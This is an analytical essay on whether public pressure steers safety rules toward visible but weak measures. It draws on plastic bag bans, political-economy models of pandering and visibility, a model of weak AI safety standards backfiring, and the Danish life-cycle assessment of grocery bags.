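# Public pressure and the drift toward visible but ineffective technology safety rules

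## The question and the terms it needs

When people worry about a risk, governments often respond with visible rules, some of which do little to reduce it. Plastic bag bans are the usual example. Since 1 January 2026, California has allowed most grocery, convenience and liquor stores to provide only recycled paper bags at checkout, for at least ten cents each (CalRecycle, *Bag Requirements at Grocery and Retail Stores*). Shoppers will notice the rule. Whether it helps the environment depends on what one measures. Fewer plastic bags should end up on beaches. But CTCN, a United Nations climate technology network, concludes from seven studies that paper bags in most cases do more harm to the climate than thin plastic ones, and that bags of every kind account for a very small share of total climate change. The rule's effect on the climate is therefore too small to matter, and possibly harmful.

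The claim under test has two parts, and the evidence could support one without the other. The first is that public pressure sometimes steers rules toward what people can see and officials can count, at the expense of what would reduce the risk most. The second is that some AI measures are more open to this than others. A single example would be enough to prove the first part, so the important questions are how often this happens, under what conditions, and what legislators would have done instead.

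A *visible measure* is a rule whose effects an ordinary voter can notice, such as a missing plastic bag or a label on a video. A *yardstick* is the outcome by which someone judges a measure, such as carbon emissions, litter or deaths. *Drift* is the movement of regulation toward what people can see and count and away from what reduces the risk most. Identifying drift therefore requires comparing a rule with a better one. If the legislature would otherwise have done nothing, a weak visible rule has displaced nothing and at worst has wasted some effort.

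*Paper compliance* means meeting a rule's documented requirements without changing the conduct that the rule's makers wanted to change. California's earlier bag law, which the legislature passed in 2014, is an example. It let stores hand out thicker plastic bags if they were recyclable and reusable, and stores did so. But no place in California would recycle the bags and customers seldom reused them, according to the office of Senator Catherine Blakespear, in *Ban on Plastic Bags being Provided at Grocery Store Checkouts Takes Effect*. Blakespear wrote the replacement law, so her office had reason to emphasize the old law's faults.

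### Two meanings of symbolic policy

A *symbolic policy* is a rule that mainly sends a message and has little material effect on the problem it nominally addresses. Political scientists use the term in two rival ways and draw nearly opposite lessons from it.

The older use comes from the American political scientist Murray Edelman. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he asked when groups with a stake in business regulation stay quiet. A group may want resources from a policy (goods or the freedom to act) and also symbols (signs that the government has a threat under control). A group that gets only the symbols can still be satisfied and stop pressing its demands.

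Edelman built this into a general account in his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman contrasted small, organised groups, which have precise information and want specific, tangible resources, with a large, unorganised public, which has inexact information and responds to signs that somebody has dealt with the threat. A statute on banking or monopolies can satisfy both by reassuring the public while giving the organised groups the resources they want. Edelman argued that because the statute calms people, it lets organised groups take more than they could have taken without it. He also observed that the provisions with the least effect on who gets what tend to receive the most publicity.

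Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, illustrated the mechanism with gas and electricity prices. Customers would protest and demand tight regulation or public ownership if private companies raised their rates at will, but few people object when a state commission approves the same increases. He reported that decades of research had found such commissions gave consumers very little protection, yet politicians still won votes by promising to strengthen them. This happens because the public is anxious and the effects of the rule are too complex for ordinary people to judge. Edelman thought that pollution laws met both conditions. The laws gave worried citizens "a sense of victory", but it was usually far from clear that there was the money or the will to enforce them.

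He noted that not all policy works like this. People in a poor neighbourhood who want a playground or a traffic light know whether they have got one. A measure can therefore be highly visible without being merely symbolic. Symbolic rules are more likely where people can easily see the rule but can hardly see its result. For example, a shopper can tell that plastic bags are gone but not whether the sea is any cleaner.

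Later writers have found Edelman too cynical. Boussaguet and Faucher, in *Symbolic Policy*, complain that he portrays leaders as self-interested people who conspire to shape what their followers believe. But in his 1973 paper he wrote that political symbols need not be deliberately deceptive and that the most powerful ones come from people who believe in them. *Symbolic environmental politics* raises the more serious difficulty that the idea of elites deceiving the public assumes the public wants the problem solved. Barry and Blühdorn argue there that much of the public cares about environmental damage but also wants to keep the way of life that causes it, so a gesture suits both citizens and politicians. Newig (2007), in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, likewise allows that citizens may be willing to let themselves be deceived. If so, public pressure for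 action may partly be pressure for a gesture, and a government that makes one has not misread its voters.

The newer use of the term drops the assumption that a symbol is a trick. In *More than Symbols*, Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer (2026) place every policy on two scales: the strength of the message it sends, and its material scope, meaning how much it costs people, pays them or restricts what they do, and how many people it affects. Building codes matter a good deal in practice but stir little emotion. A carbon tax has a large material effect. They call a policy symbolic when it sends a strong message but has little material scope, such as a rule that makes French ministers take the train instead of the plane. They accept that such a rule would hardly reduce emissions, but argue that it can change how people see a costly measure announced alongside it, by showing that those in power are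 sharing the burden. Their French respondents did support costly climate measures more when the two were combined.

Boussaguet and Faucher argue that every policy has a symbolic side. Their example is the French president's proposal, three days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, to amend the constitution so that the state could strip convicted terrorists with dual nationality of their French citizenship. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, thought the measure would have "limited practical relevance". But the proposal was also a concession to the opposition and a message to the whole country about who belonged to it. Tallent and colleagues reply that treating all policy as symbolic makes it easy to overlook how much policies differ in what they materially do.

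Tallent and colleagues' definition still leaves a gap. They measure a policy's effect on people rather than on the problem, so their definition can miss rules that inconvenience millions of people but achieve almost nothing. A bag ban, for example, has too much material scope to count as symbolic on their scales because it changes the habits of nearly every shopper, even though it has almost no effect on the climate.

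### Four kinds of weak rule

"It doesn't work" is a common complaint about visible measures, and it covers at least four different situations.

Some rules fail to achieve their stated purpose. California's legislators passed the 2014 plastic bag ban to cut plastic waste. Between that year and 2022, the weight of grocery and merchandise bags that Californians threw away rose by 47%, according to Blakespear's office. LAist's *California says adiós to plastic bags!* described the result as "Not at all what was intended." The number of bags may have risen by less, since the new ones were thicker, and the comparison includes no state without a ban. Even so, the law missed its target, since bag waste rose substantially after it passed.

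Other rules succeed, but by a narrow measure. Papp and Oremus (2025), in *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*, found that bag policies cut plastic bags' share of the items collected in American shoreline cleanups by 25 to 47%, relative to places without such policies. That is a real gain for shorelines, but it is almost no evidence about the policies' effect on the climate. The gain is also relative, and the researchers caution in the BBC's *Plastic bag bans and fees curb US shoreline litter, study suggests* that more plastic bags are turning up across the country overall.

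Third, a rule may do little itself and be useful only as a step to something else. Prospect's *Symbolic laws* defends the Brady Act, the American law that introduced background checks for handgun buyers, partly on these grounds. Its passage was meant to show campaigners that they could beat the National Rifle Association in Congress, and the article argues that such a win can make it easier to pass more effective laws. This defence depends on a prediction that stronger laws will follow, and it fails if they never do.

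Finally, a measure can do harm. *Fig Leaves, Pipe Dreams, and Myopia*, Lin's study of environmental law, gives the example of seawalls and similar coastal defences, which protect the property behind them for a time but worsen erosion on the neighbouring shore and, in the long run, erode the land they were protecting.

One measure can fit more than one of these descriptions. A switch from plastic to paper bags might be a narrow success on litter and a small harm to the climate. Lin instead sorts weak measures by how and why they arose. "Fig leaves" appear to do something about a problem without necessarily solving it, "pipe dreams" are flawed ideas that people adopted in good faith, and "myopic" solutions deal with part of a problem and may get in the way of solving the rest. This sorting helps explain how a weak rule came about, but it is less useful for deciding whether to keep the rule,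 because a rule may work even if legislators adopted it cynically and may fail even if they were sincere.

### The AI terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the set changes as new models appear. A *safety framework* is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. A *provenance mark* is a label, watermark or piece of attached data indicating that AI made or altered some content.

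Anyone watching a video may notice a label on it, but few voters will ever open a safety framework. Officials can easily check which developers have published a framework, which leaves obvious room for paper compliance. Labels have the yardstick problem too, since one can count either the videos that carry them or the viewers they keep from being fooled.

### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of study bear on the claim. One is the life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Life Cycle Assessment of grocery carrier bags* compared the bags in Danish supermarkets on 16 environmental measures and calculated how many times a shopper must use each bag to match an ordinary plastic one. Such an assessment can show what switching products would achieve if people behaved as the researchers assume.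 The result also depends on which effects the researchers count. According to Recycling Magazine, the Danish team treated the effects of littering as negligible in Denmark, which leaves out the measure on which bag bans do best.

A field study compares places or periods where a rule is in force with others where it is not. Papp and Oremus did this using records of 45,067 shoreline cleanups and the mix of state and local bag policies across the United States. Field studies show what people actually do, including workarounds that legislators did not foresee, but only for outcomes that someone has recorded.

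In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text and compare their answers. Tallent and colleagues showed some respondents an invented government announcement of a lower motorway speed limit, and showed others the same announcement with an added rule about ministers' travel. Because the assignment was random, any difference in support larger than chance would produce is due to the added rule. The method measures opinions about an imagined policy, and people may feel differently once they are driving at the lower limit.

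A case history follows a single law from the first demand for it to its enforcement, as Newig does with German laws on summer smog and on large combustion plants. It can show who wanted what, and at which stage the law lost its force. It is much weaker evidence of how often laws lose their force, since scholars have good reason to choose striking cases.

Several findings would count against the general part of the claim. One would be a long run of visible rules that reduced risk as well as obscure ones did. Lin offers a possible example, the Toxics Release Inventory, an American programme that makes facilities report each year how much toxic material they release. It sets no limit on releases and produces figures that officials and newspapers can count, yet the publicity pushed facilities to pollute less. Another would be evidence that little-noticed laws are just as ineffective, because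 public pressure could not then be the cause. Edelman's own account is consistent with this. He argues that organised groups strip a law of its benefits once the public has relaxed, which suggests that the remedy would be more public pressure, kept up for longer. A third would be evidence that small visible measures regularly raise support for bigger ones, because what looks like drift in the year a law passes may look like progress ten years later. Barry and Blühdorn allow for this when they write that symbolic action can keep up momentum until more support or better information arrives.

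The AI part of the claim would be wrong if the measures voters notice most reduced harm about as well as those only specialists track, or if both were equally ineffective.

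## Models of why politicians favour what voters can see

Economists and political scientists have built several models in which a politician who wants votes chooses a weak safety rule over a more effective one, even though voters bear the harm that the weak rule fails to prevent and everyone acts sensibly. Each model is a short list of assumptions about what people want and know, from which their behaviour can be predicted. The models differ on why the politician does this, so they suggest different remedies.

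### Votes as a verdict on competence

*Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) begins with a puzzle about India. Its governments had been very successful at preventing famines since independence, yet the economist Amartya Sen observed in 1982 that the persistent hunger of a third of the rural population was hardly a political issue. Malnutrition killed far more people than famine did, but famine deaths are easier to notice because they happen together in one place and time.

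In this model, a public good is less visible when voters find it harder to judge the government's competence from the result. Some results, such as malnutrition, are hard to observe. Others are easy to observe but have many causes. Anyone can look up a literacy rate, but it depends on parents and teachers as well as ministers, so voters cannot tell how much credit the government deserves.

The model has an incumbent government, two public goods called A and B, and an election that may or may not take place. The amount of each good that voters receive is

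z = τ + e + ε

where τ is the government's talent, e is the effort and money it puts into that good, and ε is luck. Luck plays a larger part in B than in A. Nobody knows τ, including the government. Voters see how much of each good they got, but not how the government divided its effort.

The government first chooses how much effort to put into each good. Voters then see the results and estimate its talent. With probability D, which stands for the degree of democracy, an election follows. Voters keep the incumbent if their estimate is higher than the talent they expect of an average challenger, after allowing for the two candidates' relative charisma. They vote on talent because there are no further elections, so whoever is in office afterward makes no effort and voters get only what talent provides.

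A sensible voter gives more weight to the result that luck affects less. In the model, the weight on each result is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of luck for that good. If that variance is five times as large for B as for A, an extra unit of A does five times as much for the government's reputation as an extra unit of B. The government therefore shifts effort towards A until

(marginal cost of A) / (marginal cost of B) = σ²(B) / σ²(A)

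A planner who cared only about welfare would set the same ratio of costs equal to the value voters place on A relative to B. The government's version leaves out voters' preferences. In Mani and Mukand's extreme case, the government would put more effort into A than into B even if voters got nothing from A.

Voters expect the government to favour A and allow for that when they estimate its talent, so on average this does not improve its reputation. But the government cannot stop favouring A, because voters would take the resulting drop in A as a sign of incompetence.

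A higher D makes the government work harder overall, since it has more to lose. It also widens the gap between A and B, provided that the two goods compete for the same resources and the burden of effort does not rise too steeply. B may still gain, but by less than A. Mani and Mukand cite some evidence that fits. Of about 70 million people who died in famines in the twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 lived in democracies, yet a cross-country study by Gauri and Khaleghian suggests that democracies have lower immunisation coverage than autocracies. Countries differ in many other ways, so these comparisons illustrate the model more than they test it.

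In a second version of the model, talent multiplies the effect of effort on B, the less visible good. If voters expect no effort on B, they attribute a good result to luck, so the government gains nothing by trying. If they expect effort, they give the government credit for a good result, so it has a reason to try. When B starts out neglected, a small increase in democracy raises provision of A, the visible good, and leaves B unchanged. Beyond some level of democracy, B also rises and the gap narrows. Mani and Mukand conclude that public campaigns about a neglected good can improve its supply, so the model does not treat public pressure as a problem in itself.

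The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that all voters want the same things, although Mani and Mukand sketch a case with two groups in which a minority gets its way because it can judge results better. The second is that the incumbent cares only about staying in office and making little effort, which they say they could relax. The third is that voters cannot see how the government divides its resources. Mani and Mukand defend this mainly for poor countries with unreliable accounts, and it suits California less well.

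Shoppers cannot see what a plastic bag ban does for the sea, so its environmental result has low visibility in Mani and Mukand's sense. Politicians earn credit for the ban only if voters treat the missing bag as the result, a mistake the rational voters in Mani and Mukand's model would not make. Drift toward rules like this requires voters who confuse the rule with its effect, or who are content with the gesture, as Newig thought they might be.

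### Workers with several tasks

Mani and Mukand's argument is a political version of an older one about pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for performance. One of their examples is the proposal to tie teachers' pay to test scores, which critics argued would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills the tests covered.

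In the model, an employer wants several things done and sees only imperfect measures of some of them. The worker, who dislikes risk, decides how to divide effort among the tasks. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α on measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks and nobody can measure the second. The best bonus rate on the first is then

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

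B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more costly to the worker, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the measurement error. C₁₂ matters most to the argument. It describes how effort on one task affects the cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the worker's attention and the employer should cut the bonus, possibly to zero. If it is negative, each task makes the other easier, and the case for a bonus is stronger than if the second task did not exist.

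The effect can be strong enough to rule out bonuses altogether. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the builder finds an hour on either task equally tiring, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, since a builder who did nothing unless paid for it would neglect the details under a fixed wage too.

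Their remedies are to weaken the incentives on measurable tasks, or to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Mani and Mukand point out that voters cannot really use the first remedy, because elections are winner-take-all and so the incentives are always strong. The second is more practical, since a legislature can hand the less visible work to an agency whose staff do not run for office.

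The same reasoning applies to a regulator and a company. If inspectors can check a company's documents but not its conduct, and the same compliance staff handle both, stricter document checks may leave the staff less time for conduct. The result would be compliance that exists mainly on paper, even if no one intended to cheat.

### Giving voters what they think they want

The politician in Mani and Mukand's model neglects something voters want, whereas in models of pandering the politician does what voters want despite knowing it is wrong.

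Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), consider an official who must choose between two actions in each of two periods. Voters think one of them, the popular action, is more likely to be right, while the official knows which is right. Officials value holding office and also want to leave a legacy by personally doing something they consider great. Some share the voters' preferences, but voters cannot tell which ones do.

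When voters cannot learn before the election whether the first decision was right, officials who care enough about staying in office all choose the popular action, regardless of what they know. Elections then do no good, and voters would do better to decide by referendum or to appoint an official who never faces re-election, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge. If officials care more about their legacy, elections become useful because voters can remove those with the wrong preferences. If voters are likely enough to learn the truth before the election, even officials who care mainly about office may choose the right action.

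Elected officials are also less likely than appointed ones to make the effort to find the right answer when it is hard to find, so Maskin and Tirole would leave highly technical decisions to appointed officials. They cite evidence that elections change officials' behaviour: households pay less for electricity in American states that elect their utility regulators. This fits the theory because voters can easily see their bills, but a low price does not show whether customers lost anything in exchange.

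Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a related model in 2001. Their incumbent wants to look competent, whereas Maskin and Tirole's wants to look like-minded. A more capable incumbent has better information about which policy will work, and voters may or may not see the consequences before they vote. Pandering happens only under some conditions, and an incumbent can sometimes gain votes by choosing an unpopular policy that serves the public. The model can also produce the opposite of pandering, a bias towards the unpopular policy that they called fake leadership.

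Shotts later studied the role of news coverage with Scott Ashworth. In their model, as Snyder (2011) explains in an article for Stanford's business school, voters re-elect an incumbent who took the popular action unless it is proved wrong, but re-elect one who took the unpopular action only if it is proved right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a politician is 90% sure the popular policy is wrong, and voters will learn the truth before the election with probability q. The politician wins re-election with probability 1 − 0.9q by choosing the popular policy and 0.9q by choosing the unpopular one, so the popular policy is safer whenever q is below about 56%. Even a politician who was certain that the popular policy was wrong would choose it if q were below 50%.

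Ashworth and Shotts find that good journalism usually helps with this problem. But unbiased journalists still make mistakes, and a politician may avoid a sound but unpopular policy for fear that they will wrongly condemn it. Snyder also reports that, to the researchers' surprise, an incumbent can sometimes risk doing the right thing when commentators attack only very clear errors.

Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, extends the 2001 model by assuming that voters must make an effort to learn a policy's consequences. When the effort required is moderate, voters generally examine the unpopular policy more closely than the popular one. This can keep politicians honest, but it can also lead a strong incumbent to choose the popular policy because nobody will check it. A popular rule may therefore escape the scrutiny that would show it does not work.

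Another chapter of Devdariani's thesis is about events that politicians foresee but cannot control, such as a currency collapse. An incumbent who expects a very large or very small shock, good or bad, has no reason to pander, but one who expects a moderate shock may be tempted to. After a moderately bad shock, the popular policy is a last chance to win re-election, and after a moderately good one it is insurance in case the politician's own judgment is wrong. If that is right, pandering depends on whether the policy could change the election result as well as on how strongly the public feels.

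### An illustration with ten units of effort

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no real law. A government has ten units of effort to divide between a visible measure and a hidden one. If it spends v on the visible measure and h on the hidden one, the harm avoided is

2√v + 4√h

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort does less than the one before. At equal effort, the hidden measure does twice as much good.

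Suppose a politician has ten units to spend on two safety measures, and spending v on the visible one and h on the hidden one avoids 2√v + 4√h units of harm. The best split puts two units into the visible measure and eight into the hidden one, and avoids 14.1 units of harm. But suppose voters credit the politician for everything the visible measure achieves and only a fifth of what the hidden one achieves. In Mani and Mukand's terms, luck has five times the variance in the hidden result. To maximise credit, which is now 2√v + 0.8√h, the politician spends about 8.6 units on the visible measure and 1.4 on the hidden one. This avoids 10.6 units of harm, a quarter less than the best split.

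| Who decides, and with how much effort | Visible | Hidden | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, 10 units | 2.0 | 8.0 | 14.1 |
| Politician credited for a fifth of the hidden effect, 10 units | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Politician credited for half of the hidden effect, 10 units | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Politician credited for a fifth of the hidden effect, 17.9 units | 15.4 | 2.5 | 14.1 |

In the third row, voters credit half of the hidden measure's effect. The politician still spends far too much on the visible measure but achieves about 95% of the possible benefit. Publishing one reliable figure about a neglected risk might therefore be enough to get most of the benefit.

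In the last row, pressure increases the total effort as well as distorting how it is split. Once effort is about 1.8 times as large, the distorted split avoids as much harm as the best split of the original ten units. A government that felt no pressure and divided its effort perfectly would need at least 5.6 units to match the ten badly divided ones. If it would have used only three, the pressure reduced harm despite misdirecting most of the effort. The table leaves out the burden of the extra effort. Still, we cannot infer from a lopsided set of rules that the public would have been safer if it had kept quiet.

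### Where the pressure comes from

These models take the public's beliefs as given. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to explain how a public comes to believe that a risk is serious. They began with what psychologists call the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid accident is easy to remember, so people overestimate the chance of another.

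Other people's behaviour then strengthens the belief. People who know little about a chemical hear neighbours worrying about it and take that worry as evidence, while people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Public discussion then contains more worry and less doubt, which makes the risk even easier to bring to mind. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade. They also described activists and others who deliberately try to start one, often by publicising a striking case. Politicians facing the resulting demand have little time to find out whether it is well founded.

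Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to real dangers. They proposed ways to limit the harm, such as better insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and setting up an accessible source of scientific information about risks. In the illustration above, a cascade may raise the total well beyond ten units while directing public credit to whichever measure most resembles the event that caused the alarm.

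The main reply is that the public judges risk by more than the number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), reported that experts' ratings of risk closely follow the expected number of deaths. Lay people can estimate deaths reasonably well when asked to, but when they rate a risk, they also consider whether it could kill many people at once, whether those exposed can control it, and whether it threatens future generations. On this view, a government that spends more on an involuntary hazard than its death toll would justify may be doing what its citizens, on reflection, want.

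This is a good reason not to treat every gap between expert and public priorities as drift, though it does not apply in every case. Fear of a catastrophe may express a value, but thinking that one happens every year because last year's was on television is a factual mistake. The argument also does not justify a rule that fails by the public's own standard, as California's 2014 bag law did.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

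The illustration assumed that every measure does at least some good. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how a safety standard might reduce safety. They model how companies respond to a standard, but the model has no voters, so it does not explain why a legislature would pass one that does.

A generalist company makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical screening tool. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both, with strict penalties for falling short. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The generalist chooses how much safety to build in, the specialist can add more, and the product goes on sale. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the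 safety it adds. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

Without regulation, if costs and revenue are set to one and the companies split revenue evenly, the generalist builds in 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it does no safety work. It saves the whole cost of that work and loses very little revenue, and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist has to do all the safety work and is left with a profit of about 0.005, barely enough to stay in the market. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than before the rule. Without the rule, the generalist could not have done this, because the specialist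 would have added only its usual 0.25.

With an even split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. The loss is tiny at 0.49 but grows as the standard weakens, reaching as much as a quarter near 0.375. Below 0.375 the generalist prefers to carry on as before. Above 0.5 the product must be at least as safe as it was without the rule, so the rule cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard reduces safety in this way for every division of revenue in which both companies get a share. In their own worked example, the companies bargain after the regulator has announced the standard, and the generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue while the specialist just breaks even.

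Stronger standards on both companies have the opposite effect. Suppose the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the finished product. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies could have agreed to this without a regulator, but neither could have relied on the other, because once the generalist has done its part, the specialist does better by adding only its usual small amount. The rule makes the agreement binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. Their proof covers standards slightly above the unregulated level. Standards that are far too high would drive the companies out of the market.

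The result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers pay for safety. The weak rule backfires by giving the generalist an excuse to drop safety work it would otherwise have done for profit. If the harm falls on outsiders and buyers pay nothing to prevent it, there may be no voluntary work to lose, and even a weak rule could only help. The model also assumes that regulators can measure safety exactly, and it leaves out competition between generalists. It therefore supports a fairly narrow warning about standards that are set just below what companies already do and apply only to the last company in the chain. However, the public uses that company's product, so the company is an obvious target for politicians who want voters to notice.

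### Conditions for drift

The political models and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of work have a good deal in common. Together they suggest that drift is most likely when:

- the visible and hidden measures compete for the same money, staff or legislative time;
- voters can judge the results of one much better than the results of the other, or take the rule itself for its result;
- the election comes before good evidence about what the rule achieved;
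- the politicians who choose care more about keeping office than about the result.

The case weakens if any of these assumptions fails. If a visible measure makes the hidden one easier, for instance by building an inspectorate that both can use, then pressure for the visible measure should help the hidden one too. If reliable evidence arrives before the election, the popular choice loses much of its advantage.

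The models do not show how often these conditions hold. The politician in the illustration spends 8.6 units on the visible measure because voters credit a fifth of the hidden effect, but nobody has measured that fraction for any real law. Mani and Mukand left testing their model against government spending to later work. The models also assume that a better hidden measure exists and that the government knows what it is, which is often what is in dispute. They cannot show what a particular legislature would otherwise have done.

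## Life-cycle assessments of bags, straws and other plastics

Researchers usually use life-cycle assessments to try to settle which consumer product does less harm. The most widely quoted one is the study of supermarket carrier bags that the Danish Environmental Protection Agency commissioned from the Technical University of Denmark and published in 2018. News articles took from it the claim that a shopper must use an organic cotton bag 20,000 times before it does less harm than a plastic one. The study gives both that figure and 149 for the same bag, using the same method. The difference depends mostly on which kind of environmental harm one counts.

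### How the Danish study compared bags

An assessment starts with a *functional unit*, the job that every product compared must do. In the Danish study, the job was to carry home 22 litres of groceries weighing 12 kilograms in a newly bought bag. Those figures are the average capacity of the ordinary Danish plastic bag, which is made of low-density polyethylene and weighs 24 grams. The researchers chose it as the reference bag because a survey of 19 retailers found it on sale in every supermarket.

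The researchers assumed that a shopper would buy two of any other bag that was too small or too weak for the job. They counted two paper bags, because sharp-edged goods tore the paper easily, and two organic cotton bags, because the one bag of that type in the survey held only 20 litres.

They then added up the effects of producing the material and of making, packing, transporting and disposing of the bag. They assumed that using a bag caused no emissions, which leaves out any washing. For disposal they considered burning, recycling, and use as a bin liner followed by burning. Danish incinerators produce electricity and heat, so the model subtracts the pollution from the energy they replace. When a household uses the bag as a bin liner, the model also subtracts the effects of the bin bag it replaces.

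The main comparisons include this credit for the reference bag, which lowers its climate impact from about 0.11 to 0.072 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming). The researchers calculated 15 impacts, including climate change, damage to the ozone layer, toxicity, acidification and water use. They did not weight the impacts against one another, so the study has no overall score.

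The break-even reuse, x, is the number of times a shopper must use bag A again after the first trip to match the reference bag:

x = (impact of bag A − impact of reference bag) / impact of reference bag

The formula assumes that each reuse saves the whole life cycle of one plastic bag. A conventional cotton bag has a climate impact of about 3.8 kilograms, so x = (3.8 − 0.072) / 0.072, or about 52. If people throw the plastic bag away instead of using it as a bin liner, the formula gives about 35. If they take it shopping twice, the number roughly doubles. The researchers mention the second possibility and call their results minimums.

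### From 52 reuses to 20,000

The table gives the results for cotton, with the time each would take a person who shops once a week.

| Bag | Climate only | Highest of all impacts except ozone | Highest of all impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cotton | 52 reuses (1 year) | 1,400 (27 years) | 7,100 (137 years) |
| Organic cotton | 149 reuses (2.9 years) | 3,800 (73 years) | 20,000 (385 years) |

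The researchers calculated a separate number for each impact, and the last column gives the highest. For cotton, that is the number for ozone depletion. Our World in Data's *Grocery bag comparisons for greenhouse gas emissions* (2018) mistakenly describes the column as a combined value for all the impacts, which would suggest that a cotton bag is thousands of times worse for the environment overall.

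On that measure, a conventional cotton bag does as much damage as about 10 milligrams of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, and the plastic bag as much as 1.4 micrograms. The ratio, roughly 7,100, is so large because the plastic bag's impact is minute, and it does not show whether 10 milligrams matters. It also depends on a single dataset for world cotton production.

If ozone is excluded, water use gives the highest number of reuses needed to break even. The study attributes 27 litres to the cotton bag and 0.02 litres to the plastic one, so the cotton bag breaks even after about 1,400 reuses. Without the credit for reusing the plastic bag as a bin liner, the plastic bag's figure rises to 0.044 litres and the break-even falls to about 600 reuses. The study counts every litre the same, though 27 litres may matter a good deal where cotton farmers are short of water and very little elsewhere.

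Organic cotton did worse than conventional cotton mainly because its bag held two litres less than the functional unit required, so the researchers counted two bags. When they counted 1.1 bags instead, the climate figure fell from 149 reuses to 83 and the highest figure from 20,000 to 10,000. Compared one for one, the organic bag's climate impact was 38% higher than the conventional bag's. Counting two organic bags made it 177% higher. Part of the 38% is because the organic bag was slightly heavier, and most of the rest comes from an assumption that organic farms grow 30% less cotton on the same land. The researchers had no dataset for organic cotton, so they adapted the conventional one by removing the fertiliser and lowering the yield.

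The highest figures for some lighter bags have a different fault. Counting all impacts, the study recommends at least 43 reuses for unbleached paper, 35 for polyester and 84 for recycled PET, the plastic used in drink bottles. All three match the results for freshwater eutrophication, the over-fertilising of lakes and rivers. But on that measure the reference plastic bag has a negative impact, because burning it for energy avoids more pollution than the bag causes. Avoiding plastic bags therefore cannot offset the impact of making another kind, however often it is reused. Ignoring the minus sign in the formula reproduces the published figures. Without freshwater eutrophication, the highest numbers for paper and polyester fall to the low twenties.

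Kometsopha (2019), in *Breaking down the Danish study on the environmental impacts*, rightly argues that the method put cotton bags, especially organic ones, at a disadvantage, but wrongly claims that the researchers failed to mention it. They tested the effect of rounding up to two bags and, in their summary, called this rounding the decisive choice for organic cotton. Still, in their recommendations they tell shoppers to use an organic cotton bag at least 20,000 times and put the figure of 3,800 in a footnote, so a journalist who read only the recommendations would have written much the same headline.

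The researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. Their contract had no budget for extensive data collection, so they relied mostly on existing databases and earlier studies. In several categories the data made bleached paper look cleaner than unbleached paper, which they thought unrealistic, so they used the unbleached figure for both. After the first draft, people they consulted pointed out a lighter cotton bag that the survey had missed. Including it would have cut conventional cotton's climate figure by about ten reuses. The researchers also doubted that a cotton bag could last long enough to reach the higher reuse numbers, which they meant as a starting point for discussing how long bags really last.

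The headlines also left out light reusable bags. On climate impact, a polyester bag breaks even after two reuses and a woven polypropylene bag after five, which is little more than a month of weekly shopping.

### Paper, plastic and the number of uses

In the Danish results, unbleached paper bags did slightly better on climate than the plastic reference bag, even without reuse. Most other studies are less favorable to paper. *Single-use plastic bags and their alternatives* (Ekvall, Liptow and Miliutenko 2020), written for the UN Environment Programme, reviewed seven assessments published since 2010 and is the source of CTCN's conclusion that paper usually does more harm to the climate. It estimates that, to match one single-use plastic bag on climate, a shopper must use a paper bag 4 to 8 times, a sturdy polyethylene bag 5 to 10 times, a durable polypropylene bag 10 to 20 times and a cotton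 bag 50 to 150 times.

The weight of the plastic bag is one of two differences that explain much of the disagreement about paper. According to Ekvall and colleagues, a single-use bag weighs about 6 grams in the United States, China, India and Singapore, but 18 to 20 grams in Finland, Spain and Britain. Four American bags weigh about as much as the Danish bag, so replacing an American bag saves far less plastic.

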